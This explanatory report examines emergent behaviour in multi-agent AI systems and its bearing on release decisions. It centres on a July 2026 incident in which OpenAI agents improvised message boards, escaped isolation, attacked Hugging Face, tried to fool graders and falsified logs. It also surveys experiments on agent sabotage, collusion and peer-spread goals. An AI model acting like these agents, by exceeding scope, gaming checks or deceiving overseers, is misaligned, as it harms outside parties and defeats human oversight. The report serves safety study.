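# Should unplanned behaviour in groups of AI agents change how developers release agent products?

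## What an agent release is and how groups of agents come about

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, taking actions towards a goal rather than only answering. For example, a coding agent given a bug report reads the program, changes it, runs the tests, reads the errors and tries again until the tests pass or it stops to ask. Companies sell agents for office work, web browsing, customer service and programming. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of what developers publish about their agents, covered 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. Of these, 24 had come out or gained major agent features in the previous two years.

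As AI agents become more common, they interact more often. One agent hands work to another, two agents edit the same file, or a buyer's agent haggles with a seller's. Groups like these sometimes do things that nobody planned and that testing each agent alone did not reveal. CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"* recounts the best-known case, from July 2026, in which OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, another AI company. Developers have to decide whether such evidence bears on what they release, and knowing what an agent release consists of helps them do so.

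### The product and the decision to release it

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* divides an agent into four parts. The model does the reasoning. The harness holds the instructions and guardrails the model works under. Tools are the services the model can use, such as email or expense software. The environment is where the agent runs and the files and systems it can reach from there. In Anthropic's example, a user asks the agent to file the receipts from a business trip. Without tools, the model can read a hotel bill but cannot submit it. The harness might contain a rule to flag any expense over $100. The same agent can reach different data on a company laptop than on a private phone.

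United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) defines the harness more broadly, as all the software and configuration through which a model receives context, uses tools, keeps track of its work and affects things outside itself. Under this definition, the harness also controls what one agent passes to the next, so a developer can change how a group behaves without changing the model.

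An agent product is an agent, or a set of agents, together with its tools, permissions and safeguards. Permissions determine what the agent may do with its tools. Anthropic lets users set them for each action (always allow, needs approval, block), so a user can let an agent read a calendar freely but require approval before it sends an invitation. Safeguards limit what the model will do or can reach. They include training it to refuse certain requests, classifiers that screen its inputs and outputs, isolation from other systems, and monitoring. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's regulator for digital industries, distinguishes an agent's action-space (the range of things it can do) from its autonomy (how far it chooses the steps itself). An agent that has few tools but chooses its own steps poses a different problem from one that has many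 tools and follows a fixed procedure.

At release, the developer decides whether to offer the product at all, to whom, with which permissions and at what scale. Developers usually set limits rather than simply approving or refusing a release. Before Dayos, a software company in one of IMDA's case studies, replaced its own IT helpdesk system with an agent, it scored every type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically check each step. The agent now closes about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it finds the likely cause and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes.

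Unlike the other decisions, scale can't be studied by testing one agent. Such a test can probe the agent's permissions, but it can't vary the number of agents in the population.

Four terms recur in discussions of release. A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which risks it tests for and what must be in place before it trains or releases a model. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a safety framework requires stronger safeguards. A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a model on its tests and safeguards. Staged deployment means releasing a product to more users or with wider permissions in steps, with a decision at each step. IMDA recommends a gradual roll-out because nobody can anticipate every risk. Staufer and colleagues found that half of their 30 products referred to a safety framework, but only four had a system card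 for the agent itself rather than the underlying model. So for most products there is little public evidence even about one agent working alone.

### Three ways in which agents meet

A group setting is any situation where several agents can affect one another, whether or not anyone intended it. Three such settings matter for release, and they differ mainly in who can see and control the whole group.

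The most orderly kind of group is a team inside one product, in which one agent, the orchestrator, hands out parts of a task to others, called subagents. For example, if a user asks which of ten washing machines to buy, ten subagents might each read the reviews of one machine. IMDA describes three common arrangements: agents working in sequence, each on the previous one's output; a supervisor calling on specialists; and a swarm, in which agents work at the same time and hand over to one another as needed. The developer of such a team wrote the harness and can cap the number of subagents, log every message and stop the whole team. The user sees less of what the team does. Anthropic, whose coding product uses subagents, acknowledges that the subagents' work is no longer neatly visible as a single thread of actions.

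Even here, control may be split. HubSpot's Breeze, one of the products in the index, lets businesses configure their own agents. Staufer and colleagues concluded that neither HubSpot nor the customer can see into the other's contribution or fully control it.

Many copies of one product can also come to work in a shared place without anyone assembling them as a group. Suppose that two hundred programmers at different firms contribute to the same code repository (a shared store of a program's text and its history), and each lets a copy of the same coding agent do the work. The copies can coordinate without exchanging messages, because one can change a file that another then reads and acts on. Biologists call coordination through a shared environment stigmergy, and *The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for governing the agents that companies run, applies the idea to fleets of agents.

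The repository's owner sees every change and can shut out any account, but does not see the instructions behind the changes. The developer can alter or withdraw the product for all two hundred users at once. But to see what the agents do as a group, it would have to combine sessions from unrelated customers, which privacy terms may forbid. This setting also raises the risk of correlated failure, where many agents make the same mistake at once because they share a model, a prompt or an environment.

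Groups also form when agents from different developers interact, as when a shopper's agent asks a shop's agent for a discount. Each developer can inspect and stop its own agent, but nobody can do so for both. IMDA notes that outcomes become harder to test for and anticipate once agents cross organisational boundaries, especially without access to the other system's internals. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) write in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a Cooperative AI Foundation report, that to detect emergent behaviour a model provider may need information about other providers' agents that it cannot get.

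An agent's developer often cannot tell that the other party is an agent. Of the 30 products in the index, 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. Seven published stable identifiers that websites could use to recognise them, and six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only six products, all business platforms, supported the Agent2Agent protocol, a common standard for communication between agents.

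Products from different developers can resemble copies of one product, because nearly all of the 30 products ran on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini model families. Two rival agents negotiating with each other may therefore be the same model under two names. In that case, a correlated failure can affect both companies' products, and the model's provider may be the only party able to notice it early, even though it sold neither product.

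### What "unplanned" means

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, distinguishes two kinds of research on groups of agents. In the first, every agent has an assigned role, and researchers study how well the team performs. In the second, researchers put agents in an open-ended environment and study what structure arises from their interactions. A team inside one product starts out with assigned roles, whereas copies of one product in a repository, or rival products in a market, start out in an open-ended environment.

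Structure does arise in groups of agents, at least in games. *The CASE Framework* cites experiments in which populations of 24 to 200 language-model agents repeatedly played coordination games, settled on shared conventions, and developed collective biases that no individual agent had. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) asked when a group of agents is more than a collection of individuals. His agents played a guessing game without talking to one another and with very little feedback on how the group was doing. When he gave each agent a persona, the agents came to differ from one another in stable ways. When he also told them to think about what the others might do, their contributions began to complement each other in pursuit of the goal. A guessing game is very different from a product, but Riedl produced these effects by changing the agents' prompts,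 which developers and customers also do all the time.

Unplanned group behaviour is behaviour of several interacting agents that nobody designed and that tests of single agents did not predict. Much of the literature calls it emergent behaviour, which Hammond and colleagues define as behaviour that a whole made of interacting parts shows and that none of the parts shows alone. For example, a termite colony can build a mound, although no single termite can. They distinguish this from mere accumulation. One of their examples of a social dilemma is an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. Ten thousand such assistants would ruin the town's booking systems, but a developer could have predicted this by watching a single copy, because the problem is one agent's habit multiplied. The definition also excludes attacks in which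 someone splits a harmful task between two models so that each handles an innocuous part, which are a serious danger but are planned.

When people call a group's behaviour unexpected, they may mean that nobody intended it, that nobody tested for it, or that nobody could have predicted it from the individual members. Each meaning calls for a different response.

IMDA gives an example of unintended behaviour that can be explained without a theory of emergence. In one company, a customer-support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly, while a revenue-protection agent blocks refunds above a certain amount. Anyone who reads both sets of instructions can foresee the conflict. The remedy is to rewrite the instructions or permissions, and further testing adds little.

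An experiment by Hammond and colleagues illustrates behaviour that nobody tested for. They trained one model (a version of GPT-3.5, now old) on American driving rules, which have drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, which have them pull over to the left. When the two shared a road, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Each model followed its own rules correctly, so it would have passed a test on its own. The remedy is to test the two together, which exposes the fault in an afternoon.

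Behaviour that nobody could have predicted from the members is harder to deal with. In a discussion of single neural networks, *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes the philosopher Mark Bedau, who calls a system weakly emergent if its large-scale states cannot be derived from its underlying dynamics without simulating it. If a group of agents is weakly emergent, even someone who knows everything about each member has to run the group to find out what it will do. Laboratory tests help only as far as the laboratory resembles real use, with actual customers and other people's agents. For behaviour that the tests miss, developers have to rely on staged deployment, monitoring and the ability to stop the agents.

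It is an open question how often groups of agents are unpredictable in this strong sense. IMDA argues that the number of possible outcomes grows exponentially with the number of non-deterministic agents, which can produce behaviour that individual tests cannot predict. But a large number of possible outcomes is weak evidence by itself, since nearly all of them may be alike in every way that matters to a user. People tend to conclude that nobody could have predicted a behaviour just because nobody tested for it. The definition used here requires only that tests of single agents did not predict the behaviour, even if tests of the group might have.

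### How groups fail

Hammond and colleagues sort failures by two questions: do the agents have the same objectives, and does anyone want them to cooperate?

Miscoordination occurs when agents share an objective but fail to act together on it, as on the road with the ambulance. Conflict occurs when agents' objectives partly differ and they reach a result that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for any other. The report cites a test in which language models shared a fishing lake, a pasture and a polluted river. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. Collusion is cooperation that others have reason not to want. After German petrol stations widely adopted price-setting algorithms from 2017, margins rose by 28% in places with two competing stations. This suggests that the algorithms, which were far simpler than today's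 agents, had learnt not to undercut each other without being told to collude.

Miscoordination is most likely in a team of agents working for one principal, meaning the person or firm on whose behalf an agent acts. Conflict and collusion are more likely between agents of different principals, although IMDA's refund example shows that a single company can set its own agents against each other. The authors expect miscoordination to fade as models get better at communicating and at reasoning about others, but they don't expect the same of conflict or collusion, which more capable agents may make worse. A developer therefore has more reason to hope that the next model will solve problems within a team than problems in a market.

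The report then lists seven risk factors that can lead to these failures:

- Information asymmetries: agents hold private information, which can lead to miscoordination, deception or conflict.
- Network effects: a small change in the agents or their connections can change the whole group's behaviour dramatically.
- Selection pressures: training, and the choices of those who deploy and use agents, can favour undesirable behaviour.
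- Destabilising dynamics: agents that adapt to one another can fall into feedback loops, as trading algorithms did in the stock-market crash of May 2010.
- Commitment and trust: agents that cannot make credible promises lose shared gains, and agents that can may also make credible threats.
- Emergent agency: a group can acquire goals or abilities that none of its members has.
- Multi-agent security: groups of agents open new ways to attack and new things to attack.

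Emergent agency is the most alarming factor on the list, but in February 2025 it had the least evidence. It was the only factor without a case study, and the authors knew of no example of collective agency among agents built on large language models. The events of July 2026 are the obvious candidate for a counterexample.

The authors thought that restrictions on deploying certain multi-agent systems could be useful, but left open what the restrictions should contain and where they would be feasible. A developer faces a narrower problem than a legislator, which is to decide which release decisions, if any, should differ because of evidence about groups. Suppose that two products have identical results when their agents are tested one at a time, but one also has a record of strange behaviour in groups. If the developer would still release both to the same customers, with the same permissions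 and in the same numbers, the record makes no difference to the release.

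## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

The best-documented case of unplanned group behaviour began on 12 May 2026, during a training run at OpenAI. According to a technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August, an agent needed a protein database that it could not reach, so it left a note asking any other agent that found the file to upload it. OpenAI had not meant these agents to communicate, but they left messages in an internal service that it ran so that agents could install software packages. The next day other agents found notes like this, and over time so many added their own that the service became a message board.

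### From the first notes to the disclosure

By 26 May, agents had used tips from the board to reach the internet, which OpenAI had not allowed. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the board and noticed some of the internet access. On 26 June, agents taking a hacking test gained administrator control of the package service. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day, and staff who followed it up worked out that agents in the test were using the service as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

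On 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded the service and it went down. The staff who investigated found signs of the break-in, took the service offline and rebuilt it, which also erased the board. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the board or see the significance of the agents' messages. But people at the company had seen the board in late May and again on 27 June. OpenAI's main problem up to this point was that what some staff knew did not reach the people who decided to restart the tests.

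The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark that gives an agent a program with a known flaw. The agent has to use the flaw to break in and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on it, some with enough budget to run for days. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what these agents did. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how an agent set up a first new board on the afternoon of 8 July. About five hours later, another agent, unaware of that board, set up the one that most agents came to use. It had concluded that its task was impossible and was asking for ideas. Three hours after the first message on that board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end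 of 13 July, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

The agents soon worked out how to derive the flag for any task from published material. But some had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a grader to read their logs and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. They looked for ways to fool the grader, and some hoped that data stored at Hugging Face would reveal how it worked. On 11 July, agents used exposed credentials and previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems to begin running their own commands on dozens of its servers and copying private data and code. About 700 agents took part in the attack, including over 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when it began, though METR notes that some of these may have taken part only briefly.

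None of this could have improved the agents' scores. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had obtained the flag, so the agents could have passed days earlier by submitting the flag.

When OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident, it described the motive as stealing test solutions. METR's automated analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour instead classed understanding the grader as the main motive for about 60 of them. It found 97 interested in the grader and 89 interested in solutions or other agents' records, with many interested in both. METR did not check the classifications closely, but if they are right, better protection for the answers would not have removed the main reason for the attack.

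The attack faded early on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped running at once for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July and announced a break-in on 16 July. Meanwhile, agents had turned to OpenAI's own research systems. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in the package service and used it to regain administrator control. An alert that day led OpenAI to stop ExploitGym, although nobody had yet connected the alert with the Hugging Face break-in. On 20 July the two companies compared the credentials each had found and realised they were probably investigating the same event. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly the next day. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, AI safety experts took the attack as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached a "critical" level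 of cyber capability.

### How the agents worked together

METR attributes much of the board's organisation to one agent. This agent had the same task as the board's founder but a much larger remaining budget, and the founder sent it a file of notes and handed over its research. The agent named itself PHASEONE, with a suffix that OpenAI redacted. It split the problem of fooling the grader into several lines of work, sent out hundreds of assignments and told some agents to recruit others. METR estimates that it issued about 10% of all assignments while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that came from PHASEONE, directly or through other agents.

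But the board did not depend on this coordinator. The coordinator's share of assignments fell from about 20% on 9 July to about 5% on 11 July. Other agents directed the attack on Hugging Face, which does not seem to have been one of the coordinator's priorities. Stopping that agent on 10 July would probably not have prevented the attack.

Some agents looked for security flaws, some searched for credentials, and others mainly coordinated. The agents named an owner for each shared resource, posted HOLD to keep others away from it, and posted VETO to block a plan. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign important messages so that others could verify the sender. These rules did not always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal and then went ahead. Others overwrote each other's work or ignored requests to pause.

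Some agents risked failing their own tasks to help the others. An agent stops running once it submits its answer, so it normally cannot see how the answer is graded. Several agents left behind scripts that would report on the grading to the agents still running, even though a malfunctioning script might have made their own tasks fail. Others tried methods that could make them crash. An agent known as 53927 volunteered to try forcing its own environment to reset, announced the experiment and never reported back. Within ten minutes, the others were warning one another not to repeat the experiment.

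Many of the volunteers had little to lose. Recruiters looked for agents that were nearly out of budget, and some volunteers had already seen the flag and so expected the grader to fail them whatever they did. One recruiter told a hesitating agent that its experiment would "save hundreds". The agent that first suggested reporting on the grading removed its own script minutes before submitting, because it judged the risk to its task too high. But an agent with a very large remaining budget also agreed to end its run early after others pressed it to, although METR could not determine how the experiment turned out.

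Few agents refused to take part in the attack, even though many noted in their logged reasoning that it was outside their task. One called the activity malicious and decided to stay out. Another declined to reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines but went on using stolen credentials. The agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it would be social engineering (tricking a person into granting access). A more typical agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and continued, reasoning, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR's search found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did. Some treated the board itself as the authority to report to.

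Some agents also falsified parts of the logs of their own actions. METR found agents making small tests of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, and the reasoning it saw was about deceiving the automatic grader rather than people.

### What the group added

Single agents made most of the technical breakthroughs. One found the credentials and, the next morning, the first way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers. Another was the first to run commands there. Lone agents had also behaved in similar ways earlier. On 8 May, an agent stuck on a spreadsheet task tried to break through the package service to reach the internet. In another training task, an agent meant to recreate a hidden program broke into the place where the program was stored and copied it. A developer could have learnt from testing one agent that the model would cheat and try to break out when stuck.

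The board let agents use each other's discoveries. Hundreds of agents switched to the Hugging Face attack within hours of the first breakthrough. In under 13 hours, they went from running commands on one machine to having administrator access across several of Hugging Face's computing clusters. The board also preserved agents' work after they had stopped, and it made possible the experiments on grading, which no agent could have done alone. The board also changed what agents treated as permission. OpenAI describes an agent that wrote "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused. Another agent then posted GO and set a six-minute deadline.

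METR judges that the group reached milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. Measuring the group's contribution would require a baseline of agents working alone on the same tasks with the same total computing budget. METR could not run one because OpenAI had locked the internal model away after the incident. METR's transcripts also came mostly from a search for agents that had touched the board, so they reveal little about the far larger number that never found it. METR could not tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. The agents never found a general way to fool the grader.

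METR had too much text to read, so it gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR warns that this analysis contains errors and may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the agents it studied were. The counts of agents and messages are more reliable than the claims about what particular agents intended.

The attack involved 1,200 agents, but it is also only one observation of a group, because the agents influenced one another's decisions. The evidence that agents generally tend to communicate is stronger. Agents built a message board in May, and after OpenAI erased it, they built two more within about two days, the second without knowledge of the first. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models had improvised message boards of various kinds since at least May. A developer with a similar model and a similar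 shared service should therefore expect agents to find a way to communicate. It is much harder to say how often that would lead to an attack on an outside company.

### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names four causes: reward hacking, persistence on impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals.

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the task's author did not intend. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the internal model and found that agents probed systems outside their task more as training went on. Probing earned a reward when it produced a right answer, so training reinforced it.

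The agents rarely gave up, and impossible tasks kept them looking for such routes. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join the board, and some budgets in this test were far larger than OpenAI's customers can buy.

OpenAI believes that the unauthorised communication generalised from multi-agent training, in which its models learn to hand work to other agents and exchange information with them through an official tool. In rare cases during training, agents without that tool found other channels, and the habit became more established because it helped them. OpenAI found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level during the training run, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other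 agents, rose sharply. The internal model had also been trained while the first message board existed, so it may have learnt the habit there too. OpenAI reports no experiment that separates the effect of the message board from generalisation. The difference matters to other developers. Closing an unauthorised channel would deal with a habit learnt from using it, but a habit that comes from training agents to work in teams could appear in any product built on orchestrators and subagents.

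Agents also adopted goals from their peers. OpenAI found that the agents did not consistently distrust instructions from other agents, and that some stopped reasoning about their own task and instead collected access and information for the "collective". An OpenAI researcher suggested to METR that training in collaboration might explain why agents followed assignments from unfamiliar agents, but METR did not investigate this.

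OpenAI arrived at these causes by searching old reasoning logs for behaviour it already knew about. The explanation is plausible and fits the 93% figure well, but does not establish how much each cause contributed. For release testing, it matters more that a test of one agent can reveal reward hacking and persistence, while testing how agents respond to peers requires a second agent or a convincing imitation of one.

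### How far the case resembles a product

The incident differed from a product release. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal model that OpenAI never intended to release and had trained for persistence and for collaboration between agents. The agents ran without the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests, without the instructions that steer OpenAI's products, and without "auto-review", in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen. Their assigned task was also hacking, so they were already using the relevant skills.

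OpenAI has tried to measure how much the safeguards matter. In a new test based on ExploitGym, running the models with the harness and instructions of a commercial product could reduce their tendency to break into systems outside the task by more than a factor of 100. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record OpenAI checked. Both results are preliminary and come from OpenAI itself. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the agents in the new test could read messages from peers urging them on, and such messages were a large part of what happened in July.

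The differences apply more to the attack than to the communication that led to it. The first note came from an agent that was trying to get a protein file, and the agent that tried to break out on 8 May was filling in a spreadsheet. Agents in ordinary products often run into missing files and blocked links. A product can give them a safe way to handle these problems, such as stopping to ask the user, which the agents in ExploitGym lacked.

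OpenAI was better placed to detect the attack than most developers would be, because it ran the agents, owned the service where they met and had their reasoning logs. Even so, the alert that uncovered the attack came eight days after it began. A developer whose agents meet in a customer's code repository would have less information.

About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a product that OpenAI had released to the public before it knew that Sol agents had taken part. These agents posted on the board. One reproduced a method of running commands on Hugging Face's servers, and another copied private data into a public dataset. They ran without the classifiers that protect the commercial version, but they did not use a special model built to misbehave.

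On 28 July OpenAI added to its disclosure that no model planned for upcoming release had been involved in exploiting Hugging Face. This is consistent with Sol's involvement, because Sol had already been released, but a reader could easily conclude that no product was involved. The model behind the separate break-in at OpenAI on 19 July belonged to the same family as Astra, the company's next product, but had different final training.

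OpenAI's disclosure and technical report mention no change to Sol's public availability. The company shut down ExploitGym, locked away the internal model, stopped work on models derived from it and delayed some training of its most advanced models. On 26 August, METR still described Sol as publicly deployed. Neither OpenAI document shows whether the company considered withdrawing Sol or restricting its use in groups. OpenAI's results for the commercial safeguards might explain why it left Sol on sale, but it has not published a release decision that gives this reasoning.

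### The British tests in late July

A few days after OpenAI's disclosure, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. From 25 to 28 July, agents on two of its hacking challenges took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. According to the technical paper that Willison (2026) quotes, the attempts failed and AISI knew of no real-world harm.

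Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI counted 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of 122 runs with seven models, and that 17 of the 19 came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the most serious sequence, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get a real software maintainer to accept its code, which the maintainer rejected. AISI called this the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained and possibly deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

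AISI's account is relevant to group behaviour because METR cites it when noting that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards. This makes the behaviour less likely to be specific to OpenAI's training. The figure of 10 runs in 122 does not estimate how often agents improvise message boards, because it counts runs in which agents went out of scope, whether or not they coordinated with agents in other runs.

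## What controlled experiments on groups of agents have found

It is still unknown how much the group contributed to the July attack. But in an experiment, researchers can put agents in the same situation many times and change one thing, such as the model or the number of agents. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, published on 13 August 2026, has the widest set of results. All of its agents ran on the company's own Claude models, from the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 to the newer Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5.

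### Conflict and collusion

Anthropic based one experiment on a behaviour it had seen in real use. It asked three copies of the same model to rewrite a Python program on a shared server, each in a different language. At first, none knew about the others. With every model tested, the agents soon took one another's changes for deliberate obstruction and turned to sabotage. They locked one another out of the server, shut down one another's programs and disguised their own.

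Each model went through 120 four-hour group runs. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, in which all three agents agreed to stand down or settle the matter some other way. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended with one agent shutting the others out or did not end.

In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, a truce came after one agent had won by force, done some damage and only later reversed it. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest between the programming languages. The agent assigned to Rust looked for a seemingly neutral test that Rust would probably win. The losers accepted the result and abandoned their instructions, although no user had agreed to the contest.

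Anyone who read all three instructions could have foreseen a clash, as with the refund agents in IMDA's example. The escalation is harder to foresee, and a test of one agent would have missed it because that agent would have had no rival. Since the instructions guaranteed a dispute, the experiment shows how agents handle disputes but not how often disputes arise. The agents also had administrator rights, and a developer could prevent much of the sabotage by withholding those rights.

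Anthropic studied collusion using a Bertrand game, an economic model in which sellers of identical goods each set a price and customers buy from the cheapest. If the sellers compete, the price falls to roughly what the goods cost them. Three to eight agents each paid the same wholesale price and tried to maximise their own profit. When they had a private channel, one agent suggested in the first round that they divide up the market, and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices.

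The agents still matched one another's prices to the penny when they had no private channel, by reading a public list of offers. This is weaker evidence of collusion than the explicit agreements, because agents with the same model and the same costs might choose the same price anyway. Anthropic does not report how far prices stayed above cost or how many games the agents played.

Rzeczpospolita's *Boty wchodzą ze sobą w zmowę* describes another experiment on collusion, in which researchers at Stanford University and Georgia Tech tested ten models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek. Pairs of agents worked through ten tasks and judged each other's answers, and both agents earned points for a correct verdict. The rules allowed an agent to approve an answer only after reading its partner's complete log. But the logs averaged 5,289 characters, and an agent could send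 at most 1,000 per turn, so an agent that followed the rule had to reject correct work and lose the points. Pairs colluded to approve work without the log in 94% of the task sequences.

"Collusion" is a strong word for this, since the agents solved 85–94% of the tasks correctly and so mostly approved correct work. But the result matters to any company that relies on one agent to check another. Gemini 3.7 Flash agents usually negotiated the breach openly. With GPT-5.6 Luna, one agent typically broke the rule and collected the points, and the other then copied it. Claude Opus 4.6 agents mostly ignored the rule independently. A test of one agent could reveal this last behaviour, but the other two involve a partner.

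### Identical choices and lost information

Copies of one model often make the same choice even when they have many options. In an early version of a game-building experiment, Anthropic started 30 agents at the same time, and 18 of them gave their branch (a separate line of work on the code) the same name, "mvp-game-loop". When it asked each agent in another group to build something impressive, over half wrote either a ray tracer (a program that draws realistic images) or a compiler that can compile itself. These agents could talk to one another, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

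Identical choices do more damage when the agents share a limited resource. In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system that could handle only a limited number of requests. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,000.

Part of this is accumulation, like the assistants that book every restaurant in town. But the agents may also have asked more often because others were crowding them out, and a test of one agent with an empty queue would not have shown that problem. Anthropic does not report a test that would separate these explanations, and the queue figures come from a single run. The company also expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and will not all run on Claude.

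Groups can also fail to use what their members know. Anthropic had groups of four agents discuss two options, such as two candidates for a job, and then vote. Facts that all four agents knew favoured the wrong option, while facts that only one agent knew pointed to the right one. Over 400 group runs per model, Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups on the other models did so 17–36% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance.

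Single agents that had all the facts were right nearly every time, so the difficulty was in sharing the information rather than reasoning about it. Comparison with this baseline shows developers how much accuracy they lose by splitting up the information. It does not hold the total computing budget equal, so it cannot show whether four agents justify the computing they use. If one agent can take in all the facts, the simplest remedy is to give it all of them.

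Trusting other agents more would help with this problem but would make agents easier to deceive. In a separate test, an agent made decisions, such as choosing a route, using reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the agent could catch the liar by comparing them. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. The four sources were scripts rather than agents, so a developer can run this test on one agent at a time.

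Building software together requires agents to share work as well as information. Anthropic had groups of up to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. In the largest groups, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, but completed few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, but mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and completed most of their changes. Assigning roles or making one agent chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad.

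### Teams compared with single agents

The setting closest to an ordinary agent product is a team with assigned roles and a common goal. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared such teams with single agents on the same model. In each of its 12 tasks, the profitable choice conflicted with the ethical one. Ten tasks asked for a consultant's proposal and were based on cases in which US federal agencies had acted against companies. In one, a regional bank wants higher profits. In the real case, a lender had pursued them through discriminatory loans. The other two tasks asked for software. One program recommended news articles, and the false articles attracted more views. The other decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

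The researchers ran each consultancy task 15 times and each software task 50 times, using Claude Opus 4.1 for the main comparison. Teams did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. Another model graded the ethics of the proposals against the constitution in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave. On a scale from 1 to 7, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams. Single agents also refused more often, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score, but the gap was still 2.27 points after the researchers removed the refusals. When people rated 74 of the proposals on a scale from 0 to 1, without knowing which came from teams, the average was 0.38 for teams and 0.72 for single agents.

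Transcripts of the runs suggest two causes. First, managers divided the work into pieces, and the agents tended to ignore any limit that the manager had not included in their piece. Second, the teams failed to correct their members. Agents that raised ethical concerns by email got no response, and the others stopped writing to them. In one software run, an agent that had written a balanced ranking program later approved another agent's plan to maximise false news. The team's structure made little difference across 90 different teams of 3 to 16 agents.

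Shen and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the newer Opus 4.5. They used a regression (a statistical model) to separate improvement shared by single agents and teams from any narrowing of the gap between them. Only a narrower gap would mean that better individual behaviour carries over to teams. On a scale from 0 to 1, the teams' shortfall in ethics shrank from 0.483 to 0.045 in the consultancy tasks and from 0.154 to 0.007 in the sepsis task. In the news task, single agents and teams both improved by about 0.21, leaving the gap at 0.142.

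Every task included a temptation to misbehave, so these scores do not measure how often teams misbehave in ordinary work. The single coding agent got extra rounds, and the single consultant had to simulate a discussion among colleagues, but neither measure guarantees that a single agent used as much computation as a team. With OpenAI's models, the gap between single agents and teams appeared in only some scenarios. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in teams, and GPT-5 mini agents struggled to send emails in the right format.

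### How bad behaviour spreads

The July agents adopted goals from their peers. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of spread experimentally in *Mind Viruses*. They call an idea a mind virus if an agent that adopts it then passes it to others. In their first experiment, one agent carried the idea in its instructions and could only send messages, while five others worked on a shared coding project. The ideas included a love of whales and the belief that AI should dominate humans. To make the ideas spread, the researchers had another model rewrite the instructions over several generations and kept the versions that led the most agents to adopt the idea. They counted an agent as infected only if its memory file clearly promoted the idea at the end.

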